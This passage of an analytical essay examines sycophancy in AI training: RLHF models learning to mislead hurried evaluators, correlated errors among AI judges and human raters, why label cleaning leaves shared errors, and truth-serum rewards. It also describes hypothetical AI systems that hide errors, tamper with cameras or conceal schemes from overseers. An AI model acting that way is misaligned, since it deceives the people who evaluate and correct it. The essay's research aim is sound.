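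These results are harder to interpret because the measure of difficulty was Claude 2's estimate of how probable each misconception was. Claude 2 gave 76 per cent of the misconceptions a probability below 1 per cent, so the ranking among those depends on tiny differences. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, including the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic. The researchers acknowledge that a few of their misconceptions may be true, in which case a crowd-worker who preferred the supposedly sycophantic reply would have been right.

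### Evaluators working against the clock

Wen and colleagues compared people's judgements of a model's answers before and after training it to win approval. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and 10 computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. For the questions about passages, they trained one version of the model with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This roughly imitated the students, who usually wrote only a few simple tests.

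| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after training | Wrong answers accepted before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, though the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They worked at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

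These results came from small models, and *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) cast serious doubt on them. It examined the code and found that neither reward model for the passages was given the passage, so both could judge how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was faithful to the text. The language model also lacked information during training, because the code cut its passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of them no longer contained enough to answer the question. It therefore had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

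Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the language model no longer raised its reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer language model, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but some other change must have stopped accuracy from falling as reward rose. They did not repeat the training for the other two tasks or have people judge the new answers, so we don't know how well evaluators would have done.

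The critique is therefore strong evidence against treating the original results as typical of preference training. It also supports the argument in one respect. The original reward model had no access to the passage, which made it an extreme example of an evaluator that can't check answers, and training against it produced plausible errors. When the reward model was given the passage, the same kind of training mostly produced correct answers.

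We can't learn much about prior belief from either version. Before reading the passage, an evaluator had no reason to expect one answer over the other, so her p was probably close to one half. The answers misled her by giving her a new belief rather than by matching one she already had. Wen and colleagues tested the first and last premises, that evaluators can't fully check answers and that models learn to take advantage of this, but not the premises about agreement.

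### AI judges

Developers increasingly use a language model as the evaluator because it is faster and cheaper than a person. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), earlier research found that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences over 80 per cent of the time on general chat tasks. This agreement is weak evidence that the judges can recognise a correct answer, because judges that share people's tastes may also share their mistakes.

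In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected human verdicts on whether 1,200 answers by language models were correct, including answers to a new set of difficult questions about business and finance. They compared these verdicts with AI judges' grades and had the judges answer the questions themselves. A judge could agree well with people overall and still grade poorly on the questions it had answered wrongly.

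We should expect this if a judge grades an answer by comparing it with the one it would have given. On a yes/no question, such a judge grades correctly exactly as often as it answers correctly. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, it will reject correct answers and accept wrong ones on the other 30 per cent. Its own answer acts as the prior belief in the argument, and researchers can measure it by asking the judge the question.

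Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges a correct answer written by a person, which brought their grades much closer to the human verdicts. The quality of this reference answer could matter more than the quality of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often when given good human-written references than the much stronger GPT-4o did with AI-written ones. Judges in 2026 can answer many questions that those models could not, so they should be able to grade more answers without a reference. They would still need help with harder questions, where the newest models' answers most need checking.

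A reference answer helps a judge only as far as it is complete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes judges without a reference as tending to give wrong answers too much credit, and judges that rely on a reference as giving low scores to correct answers that it leaves out. Judges that rely on a reference have in effect replaced their own prior beliefs with those of the person who wrote it. Averaging several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

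*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges without reference answers on 5,000 prompts and found that they gave most answers high ratings, because most looked good on their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge Llama 70B rated the answer that GPT-4 preferred above the other answer in 50.1 per cent of cases and gave both the same rating in 42.5 per cent. These ties weaken the direct incentive to agree, but they weaken the incentive to be correct just as much, because an answerer gains nothing from giving one answer rather than the other when both get the same score.

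### Why a judge may favour its own answers

AI judges can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later research linking this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so a judge may also favour another model that writes similarly. A judge may prefer its own answer because it thinks the answer is correct, just as the ulcer rater prefers the answer she learned at school, or because it prefers a familiar style whatever the answer says.

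Researchers could separate these reasons by having a judge compare its own conclusion, rewritten in another model's style, with the opposite conclusion in its own style. A judge relying on belief would choose the first, while one relying on familiarity would choose the second. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest that belief explains at least part of the preference, because human references reduced the judges' preference for their own answers as well as improving their grading. A correct reference can change what a judge believes about the facts without making an unfamiliar style more familiar.

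Self-preference is especially harmful when a model judges a copy of itself. The two tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. Developers can try to correct such biases by checking a small number of the judge's verdicts, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of verified answers they need by more than half.

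People can also unintentionally lead an AI judge to favour validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, then trained a small language model on the resulting grades. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played down those values. The judge did not need to share the user's belief to reward agreement, because its instructions treated agreement as kindness. The researchers had searched for values that were likely to cause trouble, and values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how common it is.

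### Telling belief from a liking for validation

Suppose an evaluator scores an answer by her probability that it is correct, and a second evaluator does the same but adds 0.10 whenever an answer agrees with her. The first has only a prior belief, while the second also likes validation. We can use the earlier formulas to predict how their score gaps would differ:

| Situation | Score gap from belief alone | Score gap with a liking for validation |
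|---|---|---|
| Confident (p = 0.8), good answerer (q = 0.9) | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Barely leaning either way (p = 0.55), good answerer (q = 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Confident (p = 0.8), excellent answerer (q = 0.99) | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Has checked that the answer is correct | 0 | 0.10 |

The two evaluators would be hard to tell apart in the first situation, because a slightly more confident evaluator who doesn't like being validated would also have a gap of 0.38. Most published experiments resemble this situation. The difference is much clearer when the evaluator is unsure, trusts the answerer or can check the answer, because her belief then gives her little or no reason to favour agreement.

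An experimenter could ask people to answer a question, state their confidence, and then score a single reply from a source with a known record of accuracy. Two opposing replies from equally good sources would work less well because they cancel out, so the reply that agrees with the person would still score much higher than the other, however good the sources are. The experimenter should assign each source's record at random so that people don't just trust the sources they already like.

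A gap that grows with confidence does not prove that people are reasoning from belief, because they may also enjoy validation more when they feel strongly about something. Koehler's finding about students with stronger beliefs therefore fits both explanations. Changing the quality of the source is a better test. If people are reasoning from belief, the gap should shrink as the source improves, whereas someone who likes validation may enjoy it even more from an expert. Letting people check the answers is informative mainly if the gap remains. Someone who still favours agreeing answers after learning which answers are correct clearly wants something besides correctness, but someone who stops may like validation and still be unwilling to reward a reply she knows is false.

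Judged by this standard, the existing studies vary widely in what they can show:

| Study | What it reveals about the evaluator's motive |
|---|---|
| Lord and colleagues | Cannot separate the two, because both predict higher ratings for agreeable research |
| Koehler | Shows a larger effect with stronger belief, which inference predicts but pride could also produce |
| Masnick and Zimmerman | Suggests more than belief, because people also found confirming results more interesting |
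| Sharma and colleagues, misconceptions | Rules out flattery of the rater, but did not measure what raters believed |
| Wen and colleagues | Cannot separate the two, because evaluators had little prior belief to confirm |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues, preference data | Cannot separate the two, because nobody recorded the raters' beliefs |
| Krumdick and colleagues | Comes closest for AI judges, by measuring the judge's own answer and then supplying a correct one |

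The evidence for a belief-based score gap is therefore strongest for AI judges, whose preference for their own answers weakens when they receive a correct one. For people, the evidence supports both motives. Sharma and colleagues' crowd-workers sometimes chose a false reply that didn't flatter them, so they must have found it convincing or liked something else about it. But the people who chose to keep talking to a sycophantic chatbot seem to have cared more about feeling understood than about getting useful advice. A company that trains on users' votes probably rewards both motives, and it can't tell from the votes alone how much of the score gap would disappear if its users could check the answers.

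## Which label errors cleaning removes and which it leaves

A company that distrusts its raters' choices will usually try to clean the labels before training on them. How much this helps depends on why a label is wrong. Suppose a rater picks an answer that wrongly blames ulcers on stress over a correct one. She may have clicked the wrong button. She may have picked the answer because it was longer, though if asked, she would have said the other was more likely to be correct. Or she may believe that stress causes ulcers.

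The wrong click is label noise, and another rater's slip could just as easily have gone the other way. Picking the longer answer is careless or biased scoring, and the rater would change that label if someone made her think about it, because it contradicts her own best judgement. The belief about stress is a shared error if many other raters hold it too. She would defend that belief because it is her best judgement.

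Many labels seem to express no firm judgement. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91 per cent of these swaps, and some praised details of the response they had rejected. They could no longer see the two responses side by side, so poor memory may explain some of the misses. But people who will defend either of two answers probably have no strong belief about which is right, and better working methods could plausibly improve their labels.

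### What each kind of cleaning does

Attention checks are questions that anyone who is reading can answer, and companies drop raters who fail them. This removes label noise and some carelessness, which usually helps. Wu flipped labels at random before training two reward models. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 33 per cent for the larger. Flipping 30 per cent of the labels nearly destroyed the signal if they were for the closest comparisons, but did little damage if they were for the clearest ones.

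However, noise also weakens a wrong signal. If raters choose the stress answer in 80 of 100 comparisons and a tenth of all labels then flip at random, 74 of the recorded choices favour stress. Training a language model on those labels at strength 1 would raise how often it blames stress from 30 per cent to 55 per cent. If the company removed the noise first, the same training would raise it to 63 per cent.

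Clearer instructions work best against biased scoring. If a rater who favours long answers is told to ignore length and choose the answer more likely to be correct, she will rely on her beliefs instead. This improves her choices on most questions, but if she wrongly believes that stress causes ulcers, she will choose that answer more reliably. The instructions could tell her the actual cause, but their writer would have to look it up first.

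Dropping raters who often disagree with the others can remove the most accurate ones. Suppose the majority is right on 80 of 100 questions. An ordinary rater sides with the majority nine times in ten, whether it is right or wrong, so he disagrees with it on 10 questions and gets 74 right. A doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time, whatever the majority thinks, disagrees with it on 23 questions, and on 19 of those the majority is wrong. A rule that excludes anyone with more than 20 disagreements would remove people who click at random, since they disagree on about 50, but it would also remove the doctor and keep the ordinary rater.

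| Form of cleaning | Label noise | Careless or biased scoring | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Removes much of it | Removes some of it | Leaves it |
| Clearer instructions | Prevents some misreadings | Removes much of it | Leaves it, and raters may apply it more consistently |
| More raters and a majority vote | Averages it out | Averages out only biases that differ between raters | Strengthens it where most raters hold it |
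| Dropping outliers | Removes the worst offenders | Removes unusual biases | Strengthens it by excluding people who know better |

### Eleven raters with one misconception

Suppose 70 per cent of a population believe that stress causes ulcers, and a company draws its raters from that population at random. A single rater will endorse the misconception 70 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 will endorse it whenever at least six of them hold it, and the probability of that is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of

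(11 choose k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k),

which comes to about 0.92.

This is the reverse case of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If jurors vote independently, a larger jury is more reliable when each juror is right more than half the time, but less reliable when each is right less than half the time.

The company may not notice, because on most questions the theorem works in its favour. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters are right on each of 80 questions, and 70 per cent share a misconception on each of another 20:

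| Raters per question | Wrong labels on the 20 questions | Correct labels on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 62% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

With 11 raters, an audit of a random sample of labels would show an improvement in accuracy from 62 to 75 per cent. But no number of raters would raise accuracy above 80 per cent, and adding raters makes the labels steadily worse on questions where most raters are mistaken. Training widens the gap between single-rater and majority labels on those questions. At strength 1, a model that endorses a misconception 30 per cent of the time would endorse it 50 per cent of the time after training on single-rater labels, and 83 per cent after training on majority labels. The company could avoid the extra harm by giving the reward model all 11 votes instead of only the winner, which would preserve the original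 split of 70 to 30, though that split still favours the misconception.

### Raters and judges that err together

Raters may share biases that come from their working conditions as well as their schooling. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that people who label distressing material under pressure may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a fifth of the labels came from raters under strain, and the strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, that response would be chosen 3 points more often overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't shrink this shift. Testing the reward model on held-back labels from the same raters wouldn't reveal it, because those labels would have shifted too.

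Correlation between raters does separate damage, by making a large dataset less informative than it looks. If k raters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a workforce of 1,000 is worth about 48 independent raters. These figures only illustrate a hypothesis, as nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

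A rater under strain might choose differently after a week's rest, in which case her bias contradicts her own best judgement. Averaging across raters can't remove the bias because many of her colleagues share it. Better working conditions might, though they wouldn't change her belief about ulcers.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between AI judges' errors by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or left it open. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost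 never agree on a wrong answer. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers.

Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. This is reasonable for questions about how people read sentences, but it means the study couldn't detect errors that the judges share with most people.

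Repeated votes from one judge add even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), a small model judging deliberately difficult comparisons was accurate 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five. Its errors had a correlation above 0.94, so the extra votes were almost copies of the first. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43 per cent, because the model was wrong more often than right.

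More capable judges make fewer errors, but their errors are more strongly correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared ten judges based on five small models with a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On the same 400 pairs of answers, the small judges were right 63 per cent of the time on average and the three large models 92 per cent. But the correlation between errors was 0.18 among the small judges and 0.56 among the large ones. Three leading models from different companies were therefore equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They make far fewer mistakes, but a second opinion from another of them is less likely to catch those that remain. The researchers don't know why the errors are so similar.

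A low correlation between raters' errors doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. In the example with 100 questions, the correlation is only 0.11, yet adding raters never raises the labels' accuracy above 80 per cent. Hossain and colleagues likewise warn that the effective number of judges doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

### Earlier warnings about limited evaluators

Alignment researchers described this limit before chatbots were widely used. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can ask candidates to explain their strategies, but can only pick the candidate whose strategy makes the most sense to an eight-year-old. Some candidates are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. The child could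 still hire one after interviewing more carefully.

Similarly, a model trained on human approval might put its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the reported returns look excellent. People may later discover some of these schemes and penalise the model, but Cotra thinks it very unclear whether it would then become honest or just get better at hiding the schemes. The models she calls sycophants pursue every kind of approval, and agreeing with the evaluator is only one way they might get it.

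*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) states the problem more exactly, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show after any plan, including plans to tamper with the camera, so it must have some internal record of the tampering. To use that record, the developers train an extra part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using people's answers as the labels.

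Training might produce a direct translator, which reports what the system has worked out about the diamond, or a human simulator, which answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video. When the people are right, both reporters give the same answer, so the labels can't separate them. When the people are wrong, only the human simulator matches the label. Shared errors therefore push training towards the simulator. Random slips don't, because neither reporter can predict them from the video, so cleaning them away doesn't remove the simulator's advantage.

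Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail. They show that good labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that training usually produces a simulator. According to Cotra, some optimists expect that a model rewarded for honesty on questions people can check would probably answer other questions honestly too.

Lang and colleagues, who give the example of a software assistant that hides an error message from its evaluator, assume that the same events always look the same to her. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to her isn't the best, a system trained on her choices must do at least one of two things. It may lead her to overestimate its work by more than the best behaviour would, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may accept worse results so that she underestimates its work less, which they call overjustification.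 Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. Collecting more labels can't help, because the proof assumes infinitely many.

They also tried a remedy that requires neither cleaner labels nor checks. If developers knew what the evaluator would believe after seeing any given record, they could infer her values from her choices. In four small simulations where ordinary training had failed, this method produced the best behaviour three times, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, her choices fitted several different sets of values, and no number of further choices would have shown which was right. With the ulcer rater, developers might use the method to infer that she wants correct answers but wrongly believes stress causes ulcers. They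 would have to know about her mistake, and the language model would need to have learned the right answer.

### The case for better labels

Many of the errors that people have found in training data and AI judges were fixable. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. After someone inspected the data by hand and corrected the ratings, the favoured response changed in nearly half of all examples. The models that seemed to learn to mislead their evaluators had trained on passages with most of the text cut off. Stronger judges are also less affected by irrelevant features. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, the smallest judge changed 32 per cent of its verdicts, while a family of stronger judges changed 12 to 15 per cent.

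A defender of cleaning can also argue that shared error can be reduced. Specialists rarely hold a misconception that is common among people who remember a school textbook. A rater with an hour can follow an argument that she could only guess about in three minutes, and better tools can help her find mistakes she would have missed. If a company keeps improving its labels in these ways, an answerer may eventually have very few mistaken beliefs left to exploit.

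Pandering to a well-informed evaluator may even be good. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would become more accurate if it always gave the answer expected by a panel that is right 95 per cent of the time. Pandering does harm only on questions where the model is right and the panel is wrong, and there will be few of these as long as the panel knows much more than the model.

This reply is strong and probably describes most of what has improved in practice, but it depends on someone having already found the answer. A company that replaced its lay raters with doctors in the 1970s would have collected the same wrong answer about ulcers from people with more authority. If models come to know more than the experts who rate them, pandering to those experts will do more harm, however qualified they are.

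### Verification by degrees

The success of expert labels also raises an objection to how we stated the conclusion. A specialist today labels the ulcer answers correctly because other people studied patients, and their findings depended on what really causes ulcers. Her label adds some of that information to the training data, as does a label from an ordinary rater who spends an hour reading medical research. These labels are cleaner, and they reduce shared error. If we reply that they count as verification, we seem to be defining cleaning to exclude whatever works, which would make the conclusion true by definition.

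We can avoid this by classifying a method by how it works, not whether it succeeds. Suppose the truth about ulcers were different, but the current raters still had the same beliefs. An attention check, a clearer instruction, a majority vote or a rule for dropping outliers would produce the same labels as they do now, because these methods use only what the raters already believe. An hour spent reading the medical research could produce a different label, because the studies would have had different results.

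If raters would cast the same votes in two possible states of the world, no calculation on those votes can determine which state is real. That is close to a matter of logic, but we need evidence to know whether a particular company's quality control consists of such calculations, and how many of its wrong labels are errors that raters share. Better labels can still be useful. The slogan "verification, not cleaner labels" is misleading because some of the best ways to get cleaner labels are partly verification.

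An expert's label is only partly a form of verification. A doctor's label gives new information about the answer to a company that has relied on lay raters. But if she scores a language model's answers from memory, the model is still rewarded for matching what she already believes, even though her beliefs are better than a lay rater's. If she looks at the patient's test results before scoring, her score depends partly on those results, so the model gains less by guessing what she expected.

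Christiano and colleagues consider how far such improvements could go. The developers could first ask a trusted person to operate the vault and label the videos herself. She would know if she had tampered with the camera, even when nobody watching could tell. Her labels would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer who checks for every trick a person might think of.

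The developers could then use AI assistants to teach people new science, so that they could recognise tricks that nobody understands today. This would also penalise the thorough simulator, but not a reporter that simulates the best-informed person the research could produce. That reporter would still give false answers whenever the system used a trick this person didn't understand. Christiano and colleagues think this could happen because training a system to predict the world well may take less computation than explaining to people everything it has learned. Each improvement corrects some errors but still leaves the reporter with a reason to say what people would believe about whatever they don't understand.

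More modest forms of verification are already practical, though how much is needed to make honesty the better strategy is a separate question. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that a panel of AI judges shares, then choosing a voting method to suit. In one test they used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight collections of factual claims. The procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time, so it has yet to show much benefit outside the conditions it was built for. Because the trusted labels come from people, they can reveal mistakes the judges share with one another, but not mistakes they also share with the labeller, unless the labeller checked the claim.

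## Ways to reward honesty without checking the answer

An evaluator could score answers by how they relate to other people's answers instead of by her own beliefs. Economists have designed such methods for questions whose answers nobody will check, such as whether a product is good. If these methods work, they disprove the argument's stronger conclusion, that only verification can remove the incentive to pander. A fixed salary also removes that incentive, but it removes the reward for accuracy too, which the economists' methods are meant to keep.

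### Peer prediction

Paying each person for matching somebody else's answer is the simplest way to use other people's answers, but it can reward dishonesty. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of a product that is equally likely to be of high or low quality. If the quality is high, 85 per cent of buyers have a good experience, compared with 45 per cent if it is low. A buyer who has a bad experience becomes more pessimistic about the product, but she still thinks the next buyer has a 54 per cent chance of a good experience. If she is paid for matching the next buyer's report, she does better to report a good experience herself.

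Peer prediction pays a buyer according to how well her report predicts the next buyer's report. The system that collects the reports uses hers to calculate the probability that the next one will be good or bad. It then pays her the logarithm of the probability it gave to the report the next buyer actually makes. A good report implies a 71 per cent chance that the next will be good, and a bad report implies a 54 per cent chance. If her experience was bad, her real estimate is 54 per cent, so she expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. The system can add a constant to make the payments positive, or multiply them so that examining the product carefully is worth the effort.

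The same method works for the yes/no questions discussed earlier. Suppose everyone starts out 80 per cent confident that the answer is yes, and two answerers each have an accuracy of 0.7. An answerer whose evidence points to no still expects the other to say yes 55 per cent of the time, so a payment for matching would lead it to say yes despite its evidence. Under peer prediction, it expects a slightly higher score for saying no (−0.69) than for saying yes (−0.71).

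These margins are small, and they depend on demanding conditions. Whoever runs the system must know beforehand how likely each experience is for each kind of product, and the buyers must share those beliefs. A buyer's own experience must also help her predict the next buyer's. Honesty is her best choice only if she expects the next buyer to be honest.

If every buyer instead reports a good experience, whatever happened, nobody gains by being the only honest one. In the example, each buyer then scores −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63, so buyers earn more by all giving the same report. Answerers who know what the evaluator believes could easily settle on reporting her belief, unless she sometimes checks. Miller and colleagues mention yes men as a related hazard.

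### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) doesn't require the system to know people's beliefs beforehand. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of people will give each answer. Each answer then earns

log(share who gave it / share that respondents predicted),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions.

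Suppose 40 per cent of respondents say that a bacterium causes ulcers, but the average prediction was that 25 per cent would. Their answer earns log(40/25), or 0.47. The other 60 per cent blame stress, but the average prediction was 75 per cent, so their answer earns log(60/75), or −0.22. The minority earns more because its answer was more common than people expected.

A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Someone who predicted 25 per cent for the bacterium loses 0.05, and someone who predicted 40 per cent loses nothing. When the two parts have equal weight, the scores add up to zero, so a group can't raise its total by colluding.

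Honest answers can expect a higher score because people's own opinions are evidence about what others think. In the product example, a buyer who had a bad experience expects 46 per cent of other buyers to have had one too, while a buyer who had a good experience expects only 29 per cent. The first buyer knows that buyers with good experiences will pull the average prediction below 46 per cent, so she expects bad experiences to be more common than the average prediction. She thinks she is probably in the minority, but if there are many buyers and the others are honest, she can expect to score 0.15 for reporting a bad experience and −0.19 for reporting a good one, so she should be honest.

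The method has had some success with people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes studies that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring formula heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise those items, even though it uses only respondents' answers and predictions. Paying participants by their scores also made them more truthful. But these participants knew whether they recognised a name, so the researchers only had to get them to say so.

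Like peer prediction, the Bayesian Truth Serum assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and that each person's opinion is informative about other people's. Prelec's guarantee also requires many respondents. Even then, honesty is only one of several equilibria. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are zero and nobody has a reason to change. Respondents could also all reverse their answers to a yes/no question, adjust their predictions to match, and earn the same scores as they would by being honest.

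### Training a language model on surprise

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used this score to train SmolLM3-3B, a small language model. They gave the model true/false questions, each with a user's opinion, and had it generate 64 responses per question. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true". They scored the responses as if each came from a different person, then trained the model towards the higher-scoring ones without using the correct answers.

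They then tested the model on 100 new questions, with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23 per cent of its answers before training and 4 per cent afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Accuracy without it fell by two points, which could easily be chance. The training therefore seems to have helped the model stick to answers it could already give, without teaching it new facts.

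The method works only if the predictions account for pandering. Suppose 30 per cent of a model's responses would blame stress if the user had expressed no opinion. The user blames stress, half of the responses copy him and the rest are unaffected, so 65 per cent now blame stress. If the predictions are still at 30 per cent, training on the scores would reward pandering, because stress scores log(65/30), or 0.77, while the bacterium scores log(35/70), or −0.69.

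The second part of the score prevents this by pushing the predictions towards 65 per cent. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest responses then score higher on average than copied ones, provided that the group is large and each response copies the user at random. An honest response is still evidence about how the others answered, whereas a copied opinion isn't. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise for a while before the predictions adjusted, and it did in four of five runs, but they ran each version only once, so this could be chance. The proof also doesn't show that training will make a model honest.

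The researchers also tried other rewards on the same model:

| Reward used in training | Change in share of answers that flip (points) | Change in accuracy under pressure (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 | +13 |
| Only the part for surprisingly common answers | +24 | −29 |
| Only the part for accurate predictions | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
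| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |

The second row fits the theory. Training failed when nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model ended up giving the same answer to almost every question when it used the training prompt. The third row doesn't fit, because the score for predictions doesn't depend on which answer the response gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The prompt told the model that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward, and this may have discouraged copying even when the claim was untrue. Alternatively, responses that sided with the majority may also have predicted it better. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the training worked on this model than that it worked for the reason the theory gives.

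Training on correct answers reduced flips about as much as the Bayesian Truth Serum did and raised accuracy by four points more, a small difference on 100 questions. An older method attaches invented user opinions to questions with known answers and trains the model to answer correctly regardless of the opinion. This reduced flips to 1 per cent and raised accuracy by 22 points, with about an eightieth of the computation. The Bayesian Truth Serum is therefore mainly attractive when nobody has the correct answers.

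It was also much less successful with other models. On the true/false questions, the share of flipped answers rose by one to three points for small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which could be chance. The share fell by nine points for Phi-3, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. In a separate test with five turns of user pushback, all five models held their positions longer after training, though the improvement was statistically clear for only three.

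Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the method rewards a model for reporting what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. If a model believed that stress causes ulcers, the training would encourage it to keep saying so, even to a user who knew that was wrong.

### Paying for agreement instead

The last two rows of the table suggest that it matters whether a reward favours surprising answers. The Peer Truth Serum rewards a response for matching another one, and rewards it more if that answer has been rare in the past. The Robust Bayesian Truth Serum rewards matches without this extra reward for rarity. It has a stronger theoretical guarantee of honesty in small groups, but it failed to reduce sycophancy. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward makes the difference. However, the robust version scores each response against only two others, so its scores are much noisier,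 and the noise could also explain why it failed.

A simpler method takes a majority vote among a model's own responses and rewards the model for giving the winning answer. If 60 of 100 responses blame stress, all 60 earn the reward, and repeated training pushes the model towards blaming stress every time. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, the same answer earns nothing if respondents predicted that 60 per cent would give it, and loses points if they predicted 75. Researchers have used majority-vote rewards to improve reasoning, but apparently not to reduce sycophancy. The danger is that once more than half of the responses copy the user, the model is rewarded for copying.

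A majority vote may be a poor guide even when no user is applying pressure. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models yes/no questions about general knowledge, common sense, expert subjects and events after the models' training. They collected 25 answers per question from each model and combined them in several ways, including majority votes and votes weighted by confidence. No method consistently beat a single answer. On events after training, every method did about as well as a coin toss.

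One of the methods was the Surprisingly Popular rule, a relative of the Bayesian Truth Serum that chooses whichever answer is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 80 per cent of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict that 95 per cent will agree. The other 20 per cent know it is Harrisburg, and predict that 80 per cent will get it wrong. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92 per cent, but only 80 per cent chose it, so the rule correctly rejects Philadelphia. It succeeds because a minority knows both the right answer and that most people don't. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of language models rarely contain such a minority.

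The models also shared many errors. When several of them got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time. They tended to agree even when there was no right answer. When the researchers showed them strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, the correlation between some models' choices was as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge can't fully explain this, so the models must also have similar habits of choosing. Making the sampling more random changed the most common answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

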